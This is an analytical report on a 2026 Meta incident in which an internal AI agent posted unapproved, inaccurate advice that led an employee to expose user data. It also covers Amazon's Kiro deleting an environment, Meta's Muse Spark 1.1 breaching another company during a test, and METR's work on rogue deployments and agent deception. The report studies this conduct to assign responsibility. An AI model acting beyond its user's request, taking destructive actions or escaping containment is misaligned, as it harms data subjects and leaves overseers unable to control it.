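| User data stayed under proper control throughout | No | None could support it |
| Nobody without authorization opened user data | Yes | Complete access logs for the two hours |
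| Some people opened it, but nobody misused it | Yes | The logs, plus an explanation for each unauthorized read |
| Meta had found no misuse so far | Yes | A description of what investigators had checked |

Meta's confirmation of the incident rules out the first meaning. Letting employees reach sensitive data they have no permission to see ordinarily counts as mishandling it, so Meta's statement is true only if "mishandled" means something narrower, such as copying, leaking or misusing the data.

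The other three meanings differ considerably in strength. The unnamed source in Engadget's summary made only the weakest claim, that there was no evidence of misuse, whereas Meta stated its claim as fact.

Meta may have had good grounds for its statement. If the exposure happened between 9 and 15 March, investigators had three to nine days to review two hours of logs before the spokesperson spoke to The Information. That is enough time if the logs were complete, but outsiders can't tell whether Meta had ruled out misuse or merely hadn't found any.

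The assurance also covers only user data. The Information reported that sensitive company data was exposed too, and none of the three statements contains a similar assurance about that data.

### "No action aside from providing a response"

Clayton's sentence about the agent is probably accurate if taken literally. By writing "aside from", Clayton concedes that the response was itself an action. The rest of the sentence is useful because people who saw only a headline about a rogue AI might assume that the agent had changed permissions or opened the data itself.

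Clayton's wording still leaves out the most important fact about the one action he sets aside, which is that nobody had approved the agent's response. "Providing a response to a question" describes what any chatbot does when its user asks it something. Here the user was the engineer, but the answer went to a different employee and to anyone else reading the thread. Someone who read only Clayton's sentence would not learn that the agent had done anything unexpected.

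In the remarks The Verge quotes, Clayton didn't deny that the agent posted without approval. He may have been responding only to the suggestion that the agent had broken into something. But he could have made the same point about as briefly by saying, "The agent posted an answer without approval and took no other action." Meta could support the claim that the agent took no other action by releasing the list of tools it used during the session, which needn't reveal any of the exposed data.

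### The alert as a sign of care

Meta's remark to the Guardian about the alert is somewhat persuasive. A company that cared little about user data might have ended the exposure without filing an incident, and Meta's staff rated this one at their second-highest severity level.

However, the alert is evidence only of how Meta responded to the failure. Somebody noticed the exposure and thought it was serious, but the controls on the data had already failed, so the incident as a whole is weak evidence that Meta protects data well. The public learned about the alert from documents that a journalist had obtained, so the alert also can't show how open Meta would have been otherwise.

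### What the law required

The broadest relevant rule is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, among other things, to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The definition covers accidents and makes no exception for a company's own staff. The same article treats "making available" as a form of disclosure. On that wording, the March exposure was probably a breach if it included data about people in the EU, even if nobody looked at the data. A breach does not require that anyone "mishandled" the data, though mishandling would make it more serious.

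Under Article 33, a company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. For Meta, this authority would normally be Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A company doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must still keep a record of what happened. Under Article 34, it has to tell the affected people only if the risk to them is high.

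Meta could have made a reasonable case for the low-risk exception, because the exposure was short and only employees gained access. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, allow a company to rate the risk lower when the data reached a recipient it can trust, such as the wrong department of the same organization. But the data was sensitive, and Meta hasn't disclosed how many people could see it. The exception would be easy to justify if the logs showed that nobody had opened any user data. If some employees had, Meta would have needed to know what they looked at and why.

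If Meta became aware of the breach on the day it happened, the deadline fell between 12 and 18 March, so a notification would have been due by the day the story broke. The Verge's report doesn't mention any regulator, but this is little evidence of whether Meta complied, because companies send these notifications to the authority, not the press. An outsider would need to know whether the data covered people in the EU, what kind of data it was, and when Meta found out to judge whether Meta had to notify.

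In the United States, Meta is also subject to a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which followed a $5 billion settlement over Facebook's privacy practices. The order requires the company to report, within 30 days, incidents in which an outside party, such as an app developer, obtained or used the information of at least 500 users in violation of Facebook's platform terms. An exposure to Meta's own employees would probably not qualify.

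Another part of the FTC order, which fits the March incident better, requires Meta to maintain controls on its data warehouse so that only employees with a business need can open tables known to contain user information. If the exposed data was in the warehouse, the incident raises the question whether those controls were good enough. A single failure wouldn't prove that Meta had violated the order, because the required privacy program has to work but doesn't have to be perfect. The missing facts are where the data was stored and how one action got past the controls, which may be among the "additional issues" in Meta's incident report.

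California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, almost certainly didn't apply. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The definition covers:

- death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or by unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
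- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Wrong advice on a forum doesn't come close to any of these, whichever model the agent ran on.

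### What Meta told investors

Companies listed in the US must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2023 they have also had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. For a company of Meta's size, a two-hour internal exposure with no known misuse would be unlikely to count as material.

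Meta's quarterly report of 30 April 2026, published about seven weeks after the exposure, described this type of risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Meta warns that its efforts to protect data may fail because of, among other causes, "employee, contractor, AI agent, or vendor error or malfeasance". The annual report from January had already mentioned errors related to AI agents. The April report also added AI agents to the list of parties that outsiders might trick into disclosing information.

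Meta had reasons besides the March exposure to expand its warnings in April, including an attack on Instagram accounts through its AI support tool that began on 17 April, so the new wording should not be read as an admission about March. Allmendinger and colleagues use that attack as one of their examples, and they note that Meta added agents to its risk disclosure without acknowledging that the risk had already become real. The same criticism applies to the March exposure. Meta told investors in April that an agent's error might defeat its protections, but that passage did not mention that wrong advice from an agent had recently contributed to an exposure of user data.

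A company can face legal claims for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data this way. A federal appeals court later let similar claims by investors go ahead, and in 2024 the Supreme Court left the underlying question undecided. But those cases concerned far larger events. The March exposure would matter legally in this way only if leaving it out misled investors about a material risk, and too little is known about the amount of data or the number of people involved to argue that it did.

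The March exposure is probably among the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected from three public databases, because two of those databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, list it. They compared 1,901 of these incidents with the SEC filings that the companies involved made before and after. Meta filed reports in January and April 2026, so the exposure would qualify for the comparison even with the wrong date the databases give it. They don't include it among the seven incidents they examine in detail.

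If the incident is included in the study, it may well count as disclosed. The study matches incidents to filings by type of risk, so a general warning counts as disclosure even if the company's filings never mention the incident. The study's coding rules classify exposed personal data as a privacy compromise, and it finds that risk in the April passage about failed efforts to protect data.

The study's other results suggest that Meta's silence about the event is normal. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Another 23 incidents (1.2%) led a company to revise its warnings to mention the technology, product or harm involved. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Meta had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand for 41% of its incidents, compared with 93% at Tesla, whose filings had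 long warned of crashes involving its driver-assistance features.

### The Muse Spark 1.1 disclosure in August

Five months after the exposure, Meta had to explain a more serious incident, this time affecting another company. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta language model, had reached the internet during a test and breached that company's systems. One of her unnamed sources said the model had also changed those systems. Meta was running the test with Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models.

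Meta confirmed the incident on Wednesday 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, though AsiaOne's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) dates the statement to the following day. Meta's spokesperson, as quoted by Willison, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. Meta said the model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", in a similar way to incidents other companies had already reported. Meta did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

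Meta's August statement resembles its March statements in some ways. Both times, Meta was confirming a story that The Information had broken. It attributed the main mistake first to the engineer who didn't make other checks and then to Irregular, rather than to the AI system. It also used comparisons that made each event seem less unusual, saying in March that a human could have given the same advice and in August that other companies' models had done the same thing.

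Meta was considerably more open in August than it had been about the March incident. It gave a technical cause and described plainly what the model had done wrong, whereas Clayton described the March post as a response to a question. A spokesperson also said Meta would "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

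Meta may have been more forthcoming than it was in March because the breach affected another company, which could have described it publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks, which made it harder for Meta to say little. Neither pressure existed in March, when the exposure stayed inside Meta and the company's own documents were the main record.

Meta does not appear to have published the retrospective by early December 2026, four months after promising it. Irregular told AsiaOne that the incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that Irregular was writing a paper on containing models during such tests. That paper might explain the misconfiguration, but only Meta can give a full account of its own monitoring and response.

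On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter with 18 questions about the Muse Spark incident and asked for written answers by 7 September (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She did not ask Meta to publish the answers, so it may have replied privately.

Her letter doesn't mention the March exposure, and Meta could answer it in full without mentioning the exposure either. In the closest question, she asks whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorized access to the internet or to external systems and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. The March incident falls outside that wording because the agent posted on an internal forum and the people who gained access were employees.

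Several of Blunt Rochester's other questions would suit the March incident, though. She asked for a time-stamped timeline from the model's first unauthorized action to the repair, and for the full instructions the model had received. She also asked whether staff had followed the required approval procedures, how Meta first detected the activity, and whether it had notified any federal agency. Answers about March would show whether the agent had ignored an instruction and how long the wrong advice stood before someone acted on it.

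### Later complaints about Muse

In November Meta faced questions about how a different agent, Muse, handled private data. Muse, a personal agent for consumers, had passed 10 million downloads since its launch in September. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), employees worried in internal posts that it was mixing up people's accounts. One employee's Muse had added two bank balances to its usual updates about fishing weather, although he had never given it any banking information. Another employee's Muse had reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had not knowingly let it read her messages there. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

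*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called these cases isolated incidents. Only Meta has the records to check that claim or the claim that "no user data was mishandled". The bank balances could have been leaked from another user's account, or Muse could have made them up, as it reportedly did with information about purchases. The employee who received them couldn't tell which. Meta could find out by comparing the balances with the accounts that other users had connected. To show that the cases were isolated, it would also need a count of similar complaints.

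## Whether the agent was "rogue"

The Information and The Verge both called the agent "rogue" in their headlines, and many later articles used the same word. The articles themselves describe an agent that published an answer its user hadn't approved, and an employee who followed that answer. The word "rogue" suggests something much broader, a machine that has escaped its owners.

### The headlines and the articles under them

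| Outlet | Headline | What the article describes |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | a "rogue AI agent" triggers an alert | an agent posted advice without the engineer's approval |
| The Verge | a "rogue AI" led to a serious incident | an agent replied publicly without approval, and an employee followed its inaccurate advice |
| The Decoder | a "rogue AI agent" caused a serious incident | an agent posted without authorization, and a second employee followed its advice |
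| Engadget | an AI sparked an incident "by acting without permission" | an unauthorized post led an employee to create the breach |
| ITPro | an engineer "trusted advice from an AI agent" | an agent responded without permission, and an employee acted on its flawed advice |

The articles barely disagree about what happened. Their headlines differ mainly in whether they emphasize the agent's post or the employee's trust in it. Of the headlines about the agent, Engadget's is the most exact because it names what the agent did wrong. ITPro's is also accurate, but it omits that the agent posted without permission.

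TechCrunch's headline was "Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents", according to the source list in ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*. The plural presumably includes the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. The Guardian reported Meta's claim that a human could also have given bad advice, which is an argument against calling the agent "rogue".

The Verge's text is more cautious than its headline. It says Yue's email agent went "more directly rogue", which implies that the forum post was a less clear case. It also attributes both events to the tendency of AI models to misinterpret instructions or give inaccurate answers, which can happen without an agent turning against anyone.

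### Acting without approval

In the weakest sense, an agent is rogue if it does something nobody approved. The internal communications that The Information saw support calling Meta's agent rogue in this sense, but they show only that the engineer didn't approve the post, and plenty of software acts without asking each time. The Verge reports that the reply was meant only for the engineer, so the post probably did go beyond what the engineer expected.

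Readers of Slashdot, a technology discussion site, objected to the word "rogue" almost at once. One asked whether the agent was "really rogue or working as designed". It could have been both. If Meta's developers let the tool post freely, it worked as designed and still did something its user hadn't asked for.

Another reader described a similar mistake. He had told a chatbot to open a pull request (a proposal to add code to a project) on his own copy of a public project, but the chatbot opened it on the public project itself. He concluded that he should stop giving such tools permission to publish code. The anecdote is unverified, but it shows how an agent can do roughly the right work in far too public a place without anything like rebellion.

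A third reader argued that "rogue" implies intent and therefore some awareness. The word doesn't always imply this, as in "rogue wave", but many readers will probably take it that way in a headline about AI. A fourth imagined an employee named Bob whose bad advice went out publicly instead of privately, and said nobody would claim that Bob had gone rogue. That seems right if Bob pressed the wrong button. But if a colleague had asked Bob to look into something and he publicly answered a third person, the colleague could fairly complain that he had overstepped. "Exceeded its authority" describes the March post better than "rogue" does.

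### Ignoring an instruction

In a stronger sense, an agent is rogue only if it acts against an instruction. Yue's case fits, because she had told her agent to wait and later told it to stop. The accounts of the March incident don't mention anyone telling the agent not to post or trying to stop it while it was running.

A request for analysis may imply that the answer should stay private, but missing that implication is different from ignoring a stated limit.

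### Escaping human control

The most alarming meaning of "rogue" is an agent that operates outside human control. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines a "rogue deployment" as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". A hypothetical example is agents that start copies of themselves on a company's servers and keep them working on something no employee assigned.

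The March agent doesn't meet this definition. The engineer had not approved its post, but had started the agent and knew it was running. The agent posted where colleagues would see the result, and the post carried an AI label. No account describes it continuing to operate in secret or resisting a shutdown.

Headlines nevertheless use "rogue" for very different events. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) ran in August under a headline about agents that had "gone rogue", after Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had itself broken into another company's systems. Someone who knew the March incident only from headlines might assume it was the same kind of event.

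METR's report is also relevant because Meta took part in it. METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, which included the week of the exposure. It concluded that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

The report's executive summary doesn't mention the Meta incident, but this is weak evidence about how METR viewed it, since a single unapproved forum post falls outside the question METR was studying. METR also gave the companies considerable influence over what it published about them. They could redact or anonymize their nonpublic information, and METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

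METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a closer comparison. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's tests and 24 from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies in the assessment supplied the other two anonymously, so either case could be the March post, although nothing indicates that it is.

METR scores each case in its catalogue for overreach and deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope. Without the session log, outsiders can't tell whether the March agent's output described the public reply as part of the task or as something the engineer hadn't asked for. The label is evidence against deception by the model, unless the forum added it automatically. On the published facts, the March post would score low on both scales,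 whereas 25 of the 44 catalogued cases combined overreach with deception.

### Claims that went beyond the record

INCIBE said that social media and some websites had sensationalized the story as an AI "rebellion", while more rigorous reports had treated it as an operational failure from the outset. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because The Information and The Verge, both of which INCIBE names, had also used the word "rogue". INCIBE also went beyond the evidence in stating that Meta had strengthened its controls on agents. It listed only "possible actions" and cited no source for any of them.

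The most common error in the retellings is to leave out the employee who acted on the advice, which makes it seem that the agent exposed the data itself. Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See* (2026) makes this error in its headline, although the article gives the correct order of events. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, includes the employee but still writes that the agent "inadvertently provided access". It also leaves out the engineer who pointed the agent at the forum thread and writes that the agent "detected" the question, which makes the agent seem much more autonomous than it was.

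The Information's article may have contributed to this error. Its first sentence links the agent's unapproved action to the exposure without describing the steps between them. That is defensible as a summary, but a writer who could read only the free opening would have to guess how the post led to the exposure.

ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, appears to have made that guess. It says the post "inadvertently opened access" to the data and that engineers who came across the post could then see restricted information. Later it refers to an agent that "autonomously posts sensitive data". It credits The Information, as summarized by TechCrunch and others, but the accounts closest to The Information's article describe a post containing advice. ComplexDiscovery acknowledges using generative AI to prepare its article, though this doesn't establish how the mistake got in.

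Another false claim, that the agent bypassed access controls, can be partly traced to VentureBeat's inference that the agent had passed every identity check. Intelligibberish cited VentureBeat for the more specific claim that the agent was using the engineer's own credentials, although VentureBeat hadn't identified whose they were. *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, on the market-analysis site SentiSense, then says the agent "bypassed" the authorization checks. Bypassing a check is the opposite of passing it, and the published evidence establishes neither for the exposed data.

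SentiSense names no source for this, but its list of exposed material (source code, business strategies and user-related datasets) is worded almost the same as ComplexDiscovery's, and both cite the same statistic about AI breaches. Probably one drew on the other, or both drew on a third text. The SentiSense page also has a short summary in which an engineer trusted the agent's advice, so it contains two incompatible accounts of the incident.

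PointGuard AI's *Meta’s AI Agent Misfire Spills Data Across the Workforce* contradicts itself in a similar way. It cites The Verge's report that the agent made no changes directly, but then says the agent's valid credentials let it "retrieve and surface sensitive data". PointGuard AI sells security software and claims its product would have detected an agent "retrieving and exposing data". That claim is relevant only if the second account is correct, because a product that watches what agents retrieve might have found nothing unusual in a forum post containing bad instructions.

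*Meta AI Agent Leaks Internal Data in Security Incident*, by Speak on the news site Villpress, gives the strangest version. In it, an engineer asks the agent to summarize a confidential design document, notices that the answer includes passages from unrelated wikis and employees' performance notes, and reports it. There is no forum question, no advice and no second employee. Speak quotes a Meta memo "viewed by TechCrunch" that no other account of the incident mentions. Speak also writes that no customer data was involved, whereas The Information reported that user data was exposed.

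Villpress may be describing a separate event, but there is no other sign of one. The story fits a well-known weakness of AI search tools, which can reveal documents their users shouldn't see. Someone who had heard only that a Meta agent leaked internal data might expect this explanation. It is unclear how the story came to include a quoted memo, and the quotation shouldn't be used as evidence of Meta's position.

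Intelligibberish makes some smaller additions. It states that the agent had reached a point "that required explicit human approval", which, if correct, would mean that Meta's tool was supposed to ask before posting. The accounts based on Meta's documents report only that there was no approval. Intelligibberish also says that "multiple sources noted" that the lack of known misuse might be "dumb luck", a remark made by Engadget's writer.

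### How two databases describe the case

The AI Incident Database doesn't use "rogue" in its own description. It describes an agent that posted inaccurate advice without approval and an employee who "reportedly followed the advice", so it includes the human action between the advice and the exposure. It qualifies almost every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly", including the exposure itself, which Meta had confirmed.

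Its standard fields are less precise. They list "Meta users" among those the system allegedly harmed, although no account shows that anyone looked at their data. They also name the agent alongside Meta as a party that developed and deployed an AI system, presumably because of how editors fill in the form, since nobody has suggested the agent built or deployed anything.

The OECD entry opens with "a rogue AI agent". Its summary describes inaccurate advice, unapproved action and the exposure, but doesn't mention the employee. The explanation below it refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta's tool was only similar to OpenClaw, and then describes agents attacking company systems and stealing data. These attacks seem to be other cases from the same news coverage, but the entry includes them in its reasons for classifying this event as an AI incident.

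The classification is reasonable, since an AI system contributed to a real exposure. But researchers who use the entry to count causes would record a malfunctioning agent and miss the person who acted on its advice. The other database includes that person, so researchers studying how often human decisions contribute to AI incidents could count this event differently depending on which database they use.

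### The case that the agent exceeded its authority

The agent's post was the first step in the incident that nobody had asked for. The engineer wanted an analysis, but the agent gave an answer to somebody else. If the answer had stayed private, the engineer could have tested it, corrected it, asked someone who knew the system, or ignored it.

On this view, an agent's authority comes from its user's request, not from what its software permits. Being able to sign company checks doesn't authorize an accountant to buy a car. Correct advice would have been just as unauthorized, though probably nobody would have reported it as an incident.

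The argument identifies a fault that Meta could fix, so it holds as a claim about causes even if a program can't be held responsible and blaming the agent leaves nobody to answer for the damage. A more serious objection is that the engineer might have approved the same answer. In that case, the agent still overreached, but this made no difference to the exposure.

One Slashdot reader doubted that the agent had posted independently. The internal communications may rely partly on the engineer's recollection, and people easily forget clicking an approval button. There is no evidence that the engineer approved the post and forgot, but a session log would show whether the software had requested approval.

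### The case that a person failed to check

AI models give wrong answers every day, and most of these answers do no harm because nobody acts on them or the action affects very little. The answer in this case led to a security incident because an employee acted on it in a way that affected other people's access to data. The employee had the power to act but could also have waited. Clayton's statement and ITPro's headline both rely on this point.

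The best version of this argument doesn't assume the employee was unusually careless. In experiments, people often follow wrong answers even when they know an AI produced them. That makes the lapse easier to forgive, but the exposure still wouldn't have happened without the employee's decision.

The argument may also apply to the engineer. If the engineer saw the post before the questioner acted on it, they could have deleted it or added a warning that nobody had reviewed it. This is a possible second failure to check, but the published accounts don't establish when the engineer learned of the post. Clayton's statement doesn't address this possibility.

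### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon had made a similar argument a month earlier. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Engadget's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

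Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfigured control was a role, meaning a set of permissions. Gizmodo quotes the company calling the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" and the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

The two sides also disagreed about scale. Amazon said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It said no customers had contacted it about the disruption, and it called the report of a second outage "entirely false". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* repeats the Financial Times' account of at least two outages, involving Kiro and another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

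Both explanations of the December outage can be right. A misconfigured role would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon's published reply doesn't address that choice. To show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need reason to think that an engineer with the same permissions and task would have been about as likely to delete the environment.

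The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) notes Amazon's explanation but sides with the Financial Times, calling the tool's autonomous actions "central to the events". It also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", which is doubtful if the role allowed them and engineers had asked the tool to make changes. The March incident has the same ambiguity, because what the software permitted may have differed from what a person wanted.

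Meta can claim more credibly than Amazon that its agent took no technical action. At Meta a person carried out the harmful step, while Amazon's Kiro reportedly deleted a live system itself. Kiro's action was therefore worse, but Meta's agent arguably departed further from its assigned task. Meta's engineer had asked only for an analysis, whereas Amazon's engineers had deployed Kiro to make changes.

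"User error" also covers different mistakes. At Amazon it meant giving a tool too much access, while at Meta it meant believing bad advice. The Decoder reports that Amazon's tools had operator-level permissions. Amazon blamed user error but still made peer review mandatory, which suggests it didn't expect users to avoid the error simply by being more careful.

### The case that Meta built a process in which both were likely

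Whatever else turns out to be true, an agent on Meta's systems could post on the forum without its user's approval, and one employee's action could expose sensitive data to people who weren't supposed to see it. Neither the engineer nor the questioner is likely to have designed both arrangements. Meta was also encouraging employees to use agents, and its incident report mentioned other issues that contributed to the breach.

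A Slashdot reader wrote that bots give wrong information daily and people follow it blindly, so the interesting part was that Meta's security had holes that such an instruction could expose. On this view, Meta should have planned for both the agent's overreach and the employee's misplaced trust, since both were ordinary events.

Shopifreaks' *Meta’s rogue AI agent triggered a two-hour security breach* (2026) reports that the engineer involved called for agents to ask explicit permission before acting on a user's behalf, and for clearer labels on AI-generated answers in internal forums. If true, that would support this reading, since it would mean that someone close to the incident thought the existing controls and labels were inadequate, even though Clayton cited the label as evidence that the questioner knew they were dealing with an AI. Shopifreaks gives no source for the claim. It could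 come from the subscriber-only part of The Information's article, but it needs confirmation.

The main weakness of this argument is the word "likely". One incident proves that the sequence was possible, but not how often it would happen. Perhaps Meta's agents had posted thousands of answers with their users' approval and this was a rare fault. Almost any accident can also look like the result of a badly designed process once people know which safeguard was missing. To avoid relying on hindsight, critics would need to show that Meta had warnings before March or had left out a protection that comparable companies were already using.

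Even so, this reading currently has the best support. The incident showed what the systems allowed, while judging the agent requires its session log and judging the questioner requires the text of the advice, neither of which has been published. This reading also explains why the other two failures did so much damage. It doesn't excuse the questioner if the advice was plainly dangerous, and the agent still overreached by posting without approval.

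### Facts that would favor each reading

| If Meta's records showed that... | They would favor the reading that... | Because |
|---|---|---|
| the engineer had told the agent not to post | the agent exceeded its authority | the post would have broken a stated limit |
| the engineer would have rejected the answer | the agent exceeded its authority | approval would have kept the advice off the forum |
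| the advice was obviously dangerous to someone in the questioner's job | a person failed to check | ordinary competence would have been enough to stop |
| the system warned the questioner that many people would gain access | a person failed to check | the questioner would have known the effect before acting |
| other agents had already posted without approval | Meta's process made the failures likely | the company would have had a reason to add a gate |
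| the change needed no second review and gave no warning | Meta's process made the failures likely | one mistaken decision would have been enough to expose the data |

Some findings would support more than one reading. If the engineer had told the agent not to post and the software let it post anyway, the agent would have been "rogue" in the second, stronger sense of ignoring an instruction. Meta would also have relied on a written instruction where it could have used a technical limit.
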